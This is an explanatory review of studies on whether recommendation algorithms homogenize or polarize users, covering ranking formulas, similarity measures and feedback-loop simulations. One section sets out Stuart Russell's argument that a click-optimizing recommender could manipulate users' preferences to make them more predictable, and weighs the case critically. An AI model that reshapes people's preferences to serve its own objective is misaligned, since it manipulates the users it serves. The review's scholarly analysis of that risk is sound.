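# Do recommendation algorithms make their users more alike or more divided? The empirical evidence

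## The question, the measures and the kinds of evidence

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service, such as videos on YouTube, posts on Facebook or X, films on Netflix, and products on Amazon. It bases its choices on records of what that user and others did before. Some critics fear that recommenders steer everybody to the same few hits, while others fear that they surround each person with content that matches his or her existing tastes and opinions, and divide societies as a result. Eli Pariser named the second fear in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*.

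Researchers in computer science, economics and political science have since tried to find out which of these happens, if either does. Their results seem to contradict each other. Some of the contradictions are real, but many arise because researchers use the same name for different measures, so the definitions come first.

### How a recommender ranks, and how the loop closes

The posts in a social media feed have to come in some order, and the usual way to choose one is to predict what the user will do with each post. Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, passes on a reading of that code by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. For each candidate post the system estimated the probability that the user would like it, retweet it, reply to it and so on,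 and then added up these probabilities with weights. If Allen's figures are right, and a retweet counts as 1, the formula began like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\,P(\text{like}) + P(\text{retweet}) + 27\,P(\text{reply}) + 75\,P(\text{reply that the author answers}) + \dots$$

So a 1% chance of a reply (0.27 points) counted for slightly more than a 50% chance of a like (0.25 points). None of these terms covers politics, variety or whether the user was glad afterwards. CSMaP cautions that the release left out key parameters and the data, so outsiders could not run the actual system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the version that X released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, using a neural network adapted from the Grok-1 language model. X (2026) explains in the notes to its code that the feed mixes posts from accounts the user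 follows with posts the system finds elsewhere on the platform. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The predictions come from past behaviour, which depended on past recommendations because users can't click on a post they were never shown. Retraining a recommender on this behaviour creates a feedback loop. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) describes a very simple version in a simulated world. More users have tastes near the middle of the range than at its edges, so items near the middle get more views. A recommender that works from view counts then promotes those items, and they get still more views even if nobody's taste changes.

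Tastes may change as well. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that behaviour and preference influence each other, so a recommender that nudges people towards certain items can, over many rounds, alter what they want. Many recommenders are designed as if each user's preferences were fixed, so *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) treats any change in the user as an unintended side effect.

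### The chain from ranking to the platform's gain

Ranking affects users in several steps, and most studies observe only one or two of them. Ranking determines *exposure*, which is everything the service shows a user, clicked or not. Exposure affects *consumption*, which is what the user watches, reads, plays or buys. Consumption may then affect *preference*, the taste or opinion that would guide the user's choices without the recommendation. Finally, what users want and do determines the platform's gain in clicks, viewing time or revenue.

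An effect can stop at any of these steps. A feed may fill up with partisan posts that the user scrolls past, or the user may watch partisan videos for a month and vote as before. A large effect on exposure is therefore weak evidence of an effect on opinion. Likewise, a study that finds no change in opinion over a few weeks does not rule out that the ranking changed what people viewed.

The most alarming version of the worry is that algorithms change users in ways that make them worth more to the platform. Its best-known proponent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers a system rewarded for click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the system presents. He argues that such a system would change what users like rather than just learn it: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable."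 It is easier to pick items that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system could get more clicks by making people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Russell repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He cited "theoretical analysis and simulations" for the claim that recommenders make users more predictable, but appealed to common sense for the link between extremity and predictability. He also complained that the companies' secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments that could test the idea. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, from December 2023, he called recommenders an early example of a machine that pursues a badly specified objective.

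If a recommender does gain from predictable users, that incentive could make users more alike without making them more extreme. A committed partisan is predictable, but so is somebody who only ever watches the week's biggest hits. The second person may be even easier to predict, because the system can draw on millions of other people's clicks.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes Russell's passage, grants that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as he describes but doubts that present ones do, because changing people is hard. Whatever a recommender gained that way might well be too small to detect, or trivial compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also separates changed preferences from new information. If a recommender introduces somebody to a channel and he then watches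 every new episode, he has become more predictable, but he may want exactly what he wanted before. A reply on the same page notes, as counterevidence, that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning, a method that can pursue later rewards as well as the next click, to decide which notifications to send. The respondent could not tell whether pursuing later rewards made any difference there.

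They disagree about the *incentive to reshape users*, which is how much a recommender could improve its own objective by changing its users' preferences or behaviour instead of matching its recommendations to them better. This incentive could be large, tiny or zero, and Russell's argument shows at most that it is above zero.

### Measuring sameness and separation

"Homogenization" means that users come to consume more similar things. "Filter bubble" here means that users with different tastes each consume a narrow range of things, with little overlap between them. Anwar and colleagues show why these are not opposite ends of one scale.

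They place every item at a point on a line, which they call its genre. For each user $j$ they take the mean $\mu_j$ and the variance $\sigma_j^2$ of the genres that the user consumed. *Inter-user diversity* is the variance of the means across users, so it is high when people's average choices lie far apart. *Intra-user diversity* is the average of the individual variances, so it is high when each person ranges widely. From these they build two measures:

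$$\text{filter-bubble effect} = \frac{\text{inter}}{\text{intra}}, \qquad \text{homogeneity} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{inter}^2 + \text{intra}^2}}$$

An example with two users, A and B, who watch two videos each, shows how the measures behave. (The variances here divide by the number of values.)

| | A watches | B watches | Inter-user | Intra-user | Filter-bubble ratio | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
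| Case 1 | −3, −1 | 1, 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.24 |
| Case 2 | −3, 1 | −1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Case 3 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In Case 1, A watches only videos on the left of the line and B only videos on the right. A's mean is −2 and B's is 2, so the means have a variance of 4, while each user's pair of videos has a variance of only 1. In Case 2, A and B watch the same four videos but have swapped one each. The filter-bubble ratio falls to a sixteenth of its Case 1 value, and homogeneity is unchanged. In Case 3, both users watch the same two videos near the middle of the line. The filter bubble is gone, and homogeneity is four times as high as in the first two cases.

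A recommender can shrink a filter bubble in two ways. It can widen the range of what each person watches, as in the step from Case 1 to Case 2, or it can move everyone's viewing toward the middle, as in Case 3. If a study reports only that the filter bubble shrank, readers can't tell which happened. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommenders that relied on past consumption had the second effect, pulling users' averages together while leaving the breadth of each person's viewing about the same.

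The homogeneity formula measures how tightly all consumption crowds together on the line, so it can miss overlap between people. If both users watch −3 and 3, their viewing is identical, yet inter-user diversity is 0, intra-user diversity is 9, and homogeneity is 0.11, lower than in Case 1, where they had nothing in common. Anwar and colleagues defend the formula because, in their simulations, it has a correlation of 0.93 with a more natural measure, the inverse of the standard deviation of everything that users consumed. But that measure also pools everybody's viewing, so it can miss the same overlap. When a study reports "more homogeneous", it is worth checking whether it measured shared items or a narrower spread.

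Anwar and colleagues report that two earlier studies of the supposed trade-off used different definitions. Those studies defined the filter bubble roughly as 1 divided by intra-user diversity, and homogeneity as intra-user diversity divided by inter-user diversity. For the same viewers and videos, moving from Case 1 to Case 2 makes users sixteen times more homogeneous under the earlier definition but no more or less homogeneous under the newer one.

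This is not a quarrel between two research groups. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble* (2026), searched for empirical work on filter bubbles, kept 116 relevant papers, and analysed 40 of them in detail to see what each had actually measured. They found three recurring patterns, which match the links of the chain above:

- In an *algorithmic exposure bubble* the narrowing appears in what the system recommends. Michiels and colleagues (2023), for instance, measured the topical and political diversity of the recommendations on two news websites.
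- In a *user-behaviour-narrowing bubble* it appears in what people click on or consume, as in the simulation by Anwar and colleagues.
- In a *preference-reinforcement bubble* it appears in what people want or believe. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared four ranking algorithms by this standard, and measured exposure too.

Two teams studying the same platform could therefore both be right even if one reports "a filter bubble" and the other reports "no filter bubble". Albert and colleagues chose their 40 papers to cover the variety of approaches, not to be a representative sample, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common each approach is. It also includes simulations with no human viewers, so "empirical" describes it only loosely. Nearly all the researchers treat the algorithm as the main cause, and far fewer varied the interface, the available items or editors' decisions.

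### Two kinds of polarization

Polarization belongs further along the chain, with opinions and feelings, and it too has more than one meaning. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, mentions at least twelve definitions. The distinction that matters most for the experiments is between *ideological polarization*, where people's policy opinions move further apart, and *affective polarization*, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. Two people may, for example, agree on the minimum wage but detest each other's parties.

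Affective polarization and polarization of policy opinions can respond differently to the same technology. Pappalardo and colleagues describe an online experiment in which Ludwig and colleagues gave 750 participants one of three news recommenders or none. Overall, the recommenders did not significantly change polarization. With prolonged use, however, a recommender that favoured negative stories increased affective polarization, while one with balanced sentiment brought policy opinions closer together. These patterns come from a fairly small experiment with no significant overall effect, so they warrant some caution, but they show why a single "polarization score" can mislead.

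Users can become more alike and more divided at the same time. If every left-wing user moves to one channel and every right-wing user to another, people become more alike within each camp and less alike across the two. If everyone watches the same clip of a politician insulting an opponent, and half of them cheer, their consumption becomes more similar even if the two halves end up liking each other less.

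### What each kind of evidence can identify

An *audit* is an outside test of what a platform recommends. Auditors often use sock-puppet accounts, which are automated accounts that imitate users, and record the recommendations they receive. If two such accounts differ only in their viewing history, any systematic difference in their recommendations must come from that history. This is good evidence about exposure, and collecting it doesn't require the platform's permission. But a sock puppet has no tastes or opinions. If it always clicks on the top recommendation, it shows where the system would lead a person who did the same, and there may be no such person. Some auditors instead use data donated by real users, which avoids this problem, but people who volunteer their data may be unusual.

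*Observed logs* record what real people did, sometimes for millions of users over years. They are weak evidence about cause and effect, and more data of the same kind will not help much. If cooking videos rise from a tenth of somebody's viewing to half over a year, the recommender may have discovered a taste she always had, she may have taken up cooking for her own reasons, or the recommendations may have given her the taste. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these three explanations are hard to tell apart for any system that keeps learning from its users, and that each could leave the same log.

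In *field experiments*, researchers or the platform deal with this by giving randomly chosen users a different feed and comparing them with everyone else. In a *holdback experiment*, a random group keeps an older version of the algorithm while the others get the newer one. Random assignment means the groups differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large for luck to explain must come from the feed.

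Most of these experiments report an *intention-to-treat effect*, which is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not everyone complied. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers assign 10,000 people to a chronological feed, and 4,000 of them switch straight back. If the feed shifts some attitude by 0.10 among the 6,000 who keep it and does nothing to the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.06. Dropping the 4,000 from the comparison would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who put up with a chronological feed probably differ from people who don't. The intention-to-treat effect is also useful in practice because it measures the average effect of trying to change people's feeds.

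Researchers express effects in *standard deviations* (s.d.), a measure of the typical spread between people, so that they can compare attitudes with hours of viewing, or one survey scale with another. If warmth towards the other party has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of 0.1 s.d. is 2 points. On a bell-shaped distribution, that moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. Effects this small are easy to miss, because a simple comparison with 1,000 people in each group has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.09 s.d. With 10,000 in each group, the margin is about ±0.03. "No significant effect" can therefore mean that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it.

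Average opinion can stay the same while a population polarizes. This happens if a new feed moves left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right by the same amount. To detect it, experimenters have to measure movement towards or away from each person's own side, or the distance between the sides.

Random assignment also doesn't isolate users from one another. Pappalardo and colleagues stress that the recommender still affects users in a control group indirectly, through the choices of users in the treatment group. Somebody with a chronological feed reads posts by friends whose own feeds an algorithm still ranks, and by authors who have learned what the algorithm rewards. The experiment measures the effect of changing one person's feed while the rest of the platform stays the same, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of changing everybody's. Such studies are also rare,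 because they need access that companies seldom grant. Pappalardo and colleagues do list one on Twitter with nearly two million users, and several on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, so Russell overstated the point when he told the Senate that large-scale experiments could not be carried out. But none of those experiments was designed to test whether a platform profits from making its users more predictable.

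A *simulation* avoids all of these obstacles. Anwar and colleagues ran 1,000 artificial users through 100 rounds of choices, with and without a recommender, and knew each user's true preference exactly because they had written it into the program. No field experiment can switch off a recommender for an entire society. But a simulation can only establish what follows from its assumptions about how people choose, and real people may choose differently. An especially important assumption is whether tastes can change. Chaney and colleagues kept tastes fixed in a 2018 simulation, and their users' behaviour still converged.

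## Simulations in which tastes stay fixed and behaviour converges

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares several kinds of recommender in the same small simulated world, where users' tastes stay fixed. They presented the simulation at a conference in 2018.

### How the simulated users choose

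The simulation has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Each item has twenty hidden attributes, and each user has twenty weights that describe how much they care about those attributes. The better an item's attributes match a user's weights, the more *utility* the user gets from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some tastes are common and others rare, but the items cover all of them about evenly, so even users with unusual tastes can find items that suit them.

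Users can't tell exactly how much they will enjoy an item before they try it. Chaney and colleagues therefore split the utility $V$ of item $i$ for user $u$ into a part $P$ that the user can foresee and a part $Q$ that the user can't:

$$V_{ui} = P_{ui} + Q_{ui}$$

The platform observes neither part. At each step every user picks exactly one item, and never picks the same item twice. The pick is the item with the highest value of

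$$\text{rank}_{ui}^{-0.8} \times P_{ui}$$

where the rank is the item's position in the user's list. The first position multiplies foreseeable utility by 1, the second by 0.57 and the tenth by 0.16. An item in tenth place therefore beats the item at the top only if the user expects to like it more than six times as much.

The simulated users could also foresee 98% of an item's utility on average, so they learned almost nothing from the recommender about whether an item was any good. It influenced them almost entirely by ranking items high or low in the list. A user who read the whole list with equal attention would choose nearly perfectly whatever the order, so the model represents impatient people more than ignorant ones. Chaney and colleagues report that their results held for other ways of discounting the lower positions.

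They ran this world under six recommenders:

- *Popularity* ranks items by how many users have chosen them and gives everyone the same list.
- *Content filtering* works from known attributes of the items and learns from past choices which attributes each user goes for.
- *Matrix factorization* starts from the table of who chose what and looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that explain it. It then recommends items that match the user on those dimensions.
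- *Social filtering* recommends what a user's contacts chose, and gives more weight to contacts whom the user's behaviour suggests he or she trusts.
- *Random* puts the items in random order.
- *Ideal* ranks items by the user's true utility, which no real system could know.

The first four recommenders have to learn from behaviour, and Chaney and colleagues trained them in two ways. In *single training*, users chose among randomly ordered new items for 50 steps. The recommender then trained once on those choices, and its lists stayed in use for another 50 steps. In *repeated training*, the random period lasted only ten steps, and the recommender retrained on all the choices so far at each of the remaining 90 steps, creating a feedback loop.

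### Overlap beyond the ideal

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' behaviour was with the *Jaccard index*, the number of items both users have chosen divided by the number at least one has chosen. If A has chosen items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B has chosen 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two items out of six, and the index is 0.33. It is 0 for users with no items in common and 1 for users with identical histories. The index counts shared items directly, unlike the measures that Anwar and colleagues use.

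Some overlap is good, since two horror fans with a perfect recommender would watch many of the same films. The simulation therefore measures homogenization as the overlap between two users under the recommender minus their overlap under the ideal recommender. If A and B would have shared one item out of seven (0.14) with ideal recommendations, the recommender has homogenized them by 0.19.

Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the one whose tastes were most similar, according to the recommender's estimates.

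With single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then fell back to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal, and the excess kept growing over successive cycles. The simulated users became more alike than their tastes warranted, without a matching gain in utility.

The comparison between the two kinds of training has a small flaw. A recommender that trains once can recommend only items from the first 50 steps, and nobody chooses an item twice, so users may have run out of good items on its list. A preliminary test gives better evidence that the feedback loop itself does harm. Chaney and colleagues used a weighting method to correct for the influence of earlier recommendations on the training data. With repeated training, this correction could raise utility and reduce homogenization at the same time.

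The users who fell furthest short of the utility they would have had under the ideal recommender also tended to be the most homogenized. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenization can push some people into worse choices, and suggest that users whose tastes don't fit the system's simplified picture may suffer most. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't show that homogenization causes the loss. If a recommender misjudges someone's unusual tastes and fills her list with other people's favourites, that error causes both the overlap and the loss.

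They also measured how unequal consumption was across items, using the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for all consumption. Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization concentrated consumption on fewer items. Homogenization and concentration are therefore separate effects, even if they often occur together.

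Users' tastes never change in this simulation, and Chaney and colleagues note that recommenders may not alter underlying preferences, especially over short periods. If the recommender were switched off, the simulated users would immediately return to choosing by their original tastes. The simulation is therefore not evidence that recommenders change people's tastes, although a researcher who had only the logs might well conclude that they do.

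### One changed line of code

A group at Princeton spent months rebuilding the simulation from its published description to test their own software for studying recommenders. Along the way they made a mistake that was more interesting than the replication.

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain that they first paired each user with the person whose true preferences were most similar, rather than the person the recommender rated as most similar. This seemed natural because true preferences never change, so the pairs stay the same throughout the simulation and across recommenders. The two versions differed by one line of code out of hundreds. With the true pairs, matrix factorization and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of the original conclusion.

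An example shows how the same kind of behaviour can count as both. Suppose that Ann and Bea have very similar tastes and Cal has different ones. With ideal recommendations, Ann chooses items 1, 2, 3 and 4, Bea chooses 1, 2, 3 and 5, and Cal chooses 6, 7, 8 and 9. A real recommender mixes up Ann and Cal, so Ann chooses 1, 2, 6 and 7 and Cal chooses 1, 6, 7 and 8. Bea still chooses 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| Pair | Overlap, ideal recommender | Overlap, real recommender | Difference |
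|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bea (truly similar) | 0.60 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Ann and Cal (similar by the recommender's estimate) | 0 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| Bea and Cal | 0 | 0.14 | +0.14 |
| Average of all pairs | 0.20 | 0.36 | +0.16 |

The recommender has made Ann's behaviour less like that of her true match and more like that of the user it identified as her match.

Winecoff and colleagues call both definitions reasonable, but the original one seems biased towards finding excess overlap. Matrix factorization and content filtering estimate people's tastes from their past choices, so users with similar estimates will often have already chosen the same things. Selecting pairs by these estimates therefore favours those with a high overlap under the real recommender, but not under the ideal one. Part of the excess overlap could come from the selection alone.

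Chaney and colleagues also based their original conclusion on users matched at random, a comparison that requires no estimates and that the changed line of code doesn't affect. Here too, every recommender except the random one raised overlap above the ideal. Popularity raised it most, then matrix factorization and social filtering about equally, and content filtering least.

The two findings are compatible. In the example, the truly similar pair drifts apart while the average pair gets closer. A recommender with an imprecise picture of its users will give similar people less in common than their tastes warrant, and dissimilar people more. The two results come from separate implementations, so any conclusion drawn from combining them is tentative. But "recommenders blur the differences between people" probably describes this simulated world better than "recommenders push like-minded people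 together".

The Princeton group recovered the original pattern once they returned to the original pairing. In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) ran 400 trials of 100 steps for each recommender and each kind of training, whereas the original had averaged ten worlds. Repeated training again homogenized users much more than single training, and after single training most recommenders again showed an early rise that then slowed or reversed. The curves did not match the originals exactly, and the group had not asked for the original code because they wanted to test whether the idea would survive a fresh implementation. The result shows that the pattern isn't a programming accident, but it doesn't show whether the measure is a good one, because the replication used the same measure.

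One detail of the replication suggests that it isn't. Under the original pairing, the random recommender seemed to homogenize users about as much as the ideal one, but Winecoff and colleagues found that the ideal recommender homogenized them far more under the true pairing. A random recommender has no useful information about which users are alike, so its "most similar" pairs are presumably arbitrary, and two arbitrarily paired users have little in common under either system.

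Results from several simulations are also hard to combine, because the simulations measure different things. According to Winecoff and colleagues' summary, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), by Masoud Mansoury and colleagues, found that the feedback loop strengthened the bias towards popular items and moved recommendations away from what a minority of users wanted. The study measured how far each user's preference distribution had shifted from its starting point, and how far apart the distributions of men and women were. Neither measure shows how many items two users share, so the study can't count as a second confirmation of the first result.

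### Simulations built on real purchases and listening histories

The users in the 2018 simulation were entirely invented. Two newer simulations start from real people's records, which gives them a realistic mix of heavy and light users, and of popular and obscure items. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Amazon purchases of 2,191 American shoppers who volunteered their histories. Its items are product categories, such as vitamins, so two people who buy different brands of vitamins count as buying the same thing. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with 1,021 Amazon shoppers and adds 366 users of Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to.

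Both simulations use the first six months of real data to set up the recommender, then generate two years of artificial choices. Each simulated user shops or listens on the same days as the real one and picks the same number of items. For each pick, the user chooses from a list of 20 recommendations with probability $\eta$, the *adoption rate*, and is more likely to pick higher-scored items. Otherwise, the user chooses independently. At the end of every simulated month, the recommender retrains on data that now include the artificial choices.

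The independent choices come from a pool in which 40% of the items are currently popular with everyone, 40% are things the user has often chosen before, and 20% are random unfamiliar items. Within the pool, items with a higher value of the following formula are more likely picks:

$$V_{ui} = c_u + G_u \log(1+s_i) + \frac{\lambda}{1+s_i} + \text{noise}$$

Here $s_i$ is the item's popularity, $G_u$ is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past consumption, $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and $c_u$ is the user's average number of interactions. Since $c_u$ is the same for every item, it has no effect on the choice. None of the other terms measures whether the user likes the item, so personal taste enters only through the share of the pool that comes from the user's own history.

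These users' tastes are therefore not strictly fixed, because the simulation recalculates the pool and the formula from what they have done so far. The formula also creates a small feedback loop, because the more unevenly somebody has consumed in the past, the larger $G_u$ becomes and the more strongly popular items attract that person next time. Barlacchi and colleagues fairly describe the choice model as a structured null model, something between pure popularity and pure chance. In 2025 they listed price, brand loyalty and the wish for novelty among the things it leaves out, so it is not a realistic model of shoppers.

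#### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

In the 2025 simulation, moving from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by between 11% and 35%, depending on the recommender. This means that, on average, people spread their purchases more evenly across the items they bought. But total demand became more concentrated under most of the recommenders, and the loss of collective diversity reached 28% under one called LightGCN.

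Researchers call it the *diversity paradox* when each person's purchases become more varied but overall sales become more concentrated. Barlacchi and colleagues trace it to *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), by Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar. Suppose one shopper buys only tea, another only olives and a third only paint, all in equal amounts. A recommender then persuades each of them to buy the same amount of coffee as well. Each shopper now buys two products instead of one, but coffee makes up half of all sales, whereas each product previously made up a third.

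In the 2026 simulation, the pattern depended on the market. On Amazon, individual diversity changed only mildly with adoption, while collective concentration rose a lot. Under a recommender called SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one illustration with the same recommender, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. As adoption rose on Last.fm, individual listening became much more even, and collective concentration hardly changed.

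The individual Gini coefficient is an odd measure of variety, though, because it measures only how evenly a person's consumption is spread across items they have consumed at least once. Somebody who buys coffee and batteries ten times each, and nothing else, scores 0, the most diverse score possible, while somebody who buys coffee ten times and nine other things once each scores 0.43 and counts as less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues found this problem in their own results, where Last.fm listeners under SpectralCF became more "diverse" mostly by redistributing their plays among artists they already listened to.

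#### Why individual variety also falls over time

The main new claim of 2026 is that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. Barlacchi and colleagues followed each simulated population month by month at a constant adoption rate, and individual diversity fell throughout, under every recommender and in both datasets. They conclude that the gain in individual diversity from higher adoption is illusory.

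The second half of that conclusion is hard to accept as a finding about recommenders. They tested adoption rates including zero and report the same decline, along similar paths, at every rate. A recommender that nobody follows can't narrow anyone's purchases. At full adoption the recommender must cause the decline, because it supplies every choice, but simulated people left to their own habits narrow in much the same way. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates in the same month, as in an experiment with a control group. In that comparison, more adoption mostly meant *more* individual diversity.

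When nobody follows the recommendations, the decline may come from the independent choice model, which keeps offering people what they have bought before and what everyone else is buying. It may also come from the way the Gini coefficient is calculated. A shopper who has bought four things once each has a coefficient of 0. If she goes on to buy coffee every week and the other three things occasionally, her coefficient rises as her history gets longer, even though her habits have not changed.

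#### Which recommenders homogenize

How overlap between users changes depends heavily on the recommender. Both papers measure it with the average Jaccard index over *all* pairs of users, which avoids the pairing problem. In 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues found that going from no adoption to full adoption raised the index by up to 110% under LightGCN, also strongly under MultiVAE, and moderately under BPR and SpectralCF. The index fell slightly under ItemKNN, which recommends things that people tend to buy together with what the user already has, and by up to 33% under NeuMF, a neural network that extends matrix factorization. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders at predicting real purchases, so at least in this setting a platform could have kept its customers different from one another without giving up accuracy.

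LightGCN's result arose because it recommended only the 20 most popular items to everybody, so it had in effect stopped personalizing. When a recommender draws on a small part of the catalogue, people who follow it are bound to overlap in what they choose. The 2026 results fit this explanation. On Amazon, user similarity more than doubled under SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR. In a test before the simulation began, these three recommended only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the available items, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. On Last.fm, the largest increase in similarity was only about 15%, under DCN-V2, which had the narrowest coverage of the eight on that dataset.

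The rankings are not very stable, however. BPR and SpectralCF homogenized behaviour moderately in the 2025 study but were among the most homogenizing algorithms in the 2026 study, although both studies used data from the same collection of Amazon purchases. The studies differed in which shoppers they included, how they configured the recommenders and how much past data they used in each retraining. The rankings are therefore a poor basis for advising a company to choose NeuMF over BPR.

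A more robust finding is that the algorithm matters. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, by Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, describes an earlier simulation in which Jannach and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on film and music data. Algorithms of similar accuracy produced very different biases. In the paper's own simulation, users have no tastes and pick at random from a list of 30 recommendations. Some of the recommenders still lost diversity and leaned more towards popular items over time, so this kind of convergence doesn't require any user psychology.

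### Generative recommenders and language-model users

Most of these systems score every item in the catalogue and recommend the highest-scoring ones. Some newer systems, *generative recommenders*, represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. The first code roughly picks a region of the catalogue, and later codes narrow it down. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec.

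They also replaced the formula for user choice with a language model. For each of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games, the model (Qwen3-8B) wrote a first-person profile from the buyer's real Amazon history. In each of 15 cycles, the recommender offered five items, the model picked one based on the profile and the user's recent choices, and the recommender retrained. Every five cycles, the model rewrote the profile to reflect what the user had been choosing. These users' tastes can therefore drift, so the simulation falls between those with fixed tastes and those in which recommendations change tastes.

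Yang and colleagues measured what users were shown rather than what they consumed. For office products, the average Jaccard overlap between two users' recommendation lists at the end of the simulation was 0.223 under SASRec, 0.138 under Mamba4Rec, 0.108 under TIGER and 0.064 under OneRec. They conclude that generative recommenders, here TIGER and OneRec, generally homogenize less. The results for toys and games are mixed. TIGER ended with the lowest overlap, at 0.014, but OneRec ended with the highest, at 0.057, slightly above SASRec's 0.050.

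Exposure also became more concentrated on a few items under all four systems. For toys and games, it ended up more concentrated under both generative recommenders than under either conventional one. The codes that TIGER used to identify items narrowed as well. For office products, its ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of its recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last, so by then most of its recommendations came from a few regions of the catalogue.

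An advantage of simulating users with a language model rather than a formula is that they respond to what an item is. For example, a simulated buyer whose profile mentions watercolours can pass over a popular stapler. The setup is a reasonable way to compare the four recommenders because they all faced the same artificial population with the same histories. However, each configuration was run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

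The simulation by Yang and colleagues is a poor way to find out how much real people would converge. They did not check the simulated choices against real ones on the same data, and they warn against treating the size of the effects as a real-world estimate. Simulated users must pick one of five recommended items every time, which amounts to an adoption rate of 1. They can't search, leave without buying or go to another shop. One language model also makes the choices for all 19,412 toy buyers. If it generally favours certain products, thousands of supposedly different people will share that bias and the recommender will learn it from them. A run with random recommendations might have shown how much of the convergence came from the model's biases, but the study compared only the four trained recommenders.

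## Models in which recommendations change tastes

Chaney and colleagues kept their simulated users' tastes fixed, but in other models each recommendation changes what the user will want next. These models can produce much more dramatic results, such as a whole population splitting into two opposite camps, but the results depend on how the modeller assumes people react to what they see.

### Interest that grows or shrinks with each showing

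The simplest version treats interest as a quantity. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a paper from DeepMind, use a number $\mu$ for a user's interest in an item. It can be positive or negative, without limit. The user clicks on the item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, which is 50% at $\mu = 0$ and 73% at $\mu = 1$. Each showing then changes the interest by a small amount $\delta$:

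$$\mu_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \mu_t + \delta & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t - \delta & \text{after no click} \end{cases}$$

If $\delta$ is positive, a user with $\mu = 1$ clicks more often than not, so her interest tends to rise and she clicks even more often. If a user starts at $-1$, her interest tends to fall. With enough showings, interest moves towards plus or minus infinity, which Jiang and colleagues call degeneracy.

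In this model the recommender mostly affects how fast the user's interests change. The simulation had one user, 100 items and five recommendations per step, for 5,000 steps. Interests changed fastest under a recommender that was given every item's $\delta$ and showed the items with the largest values. The next fastest was one that was given the user's exact current interests, followed by two algorithms that learn from clicks while trying uncertain items (Thompson sampling and UCB), and then a recommender that picked at random. All except the random one soon narrowed their recommendations to about five items.

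A supply of new items can stop the drift, because interest in an item can't run to an extreme if the user sees it only a few times. UCB, which always tries unseen items first, stopped the drift even when new items arrived more and more slowly. Thompson sampling needed a steady supply, and the two all-knowing recommenders drove interest to extremes however fast the pool grew. An "item" in this model can also be a whole category, such as football, so the new videos that real platforms constantly add may not count as new items.

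Whether interest runs away depends on the sign of the feedback. Jiang and colleagues analyse a version in which each showing multiplies interest by $1+k$ (leaving out a constant). With $k = 0.1$, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings. With $k = -0.1$, it shrinks to 0.35. Their simulation draws $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so a click lowers interest for about half of the items. They state that interest goes to an extreme for every item, but this can't be right for that half, because a very keen user clicks almost every time and each click brings her interest back down.

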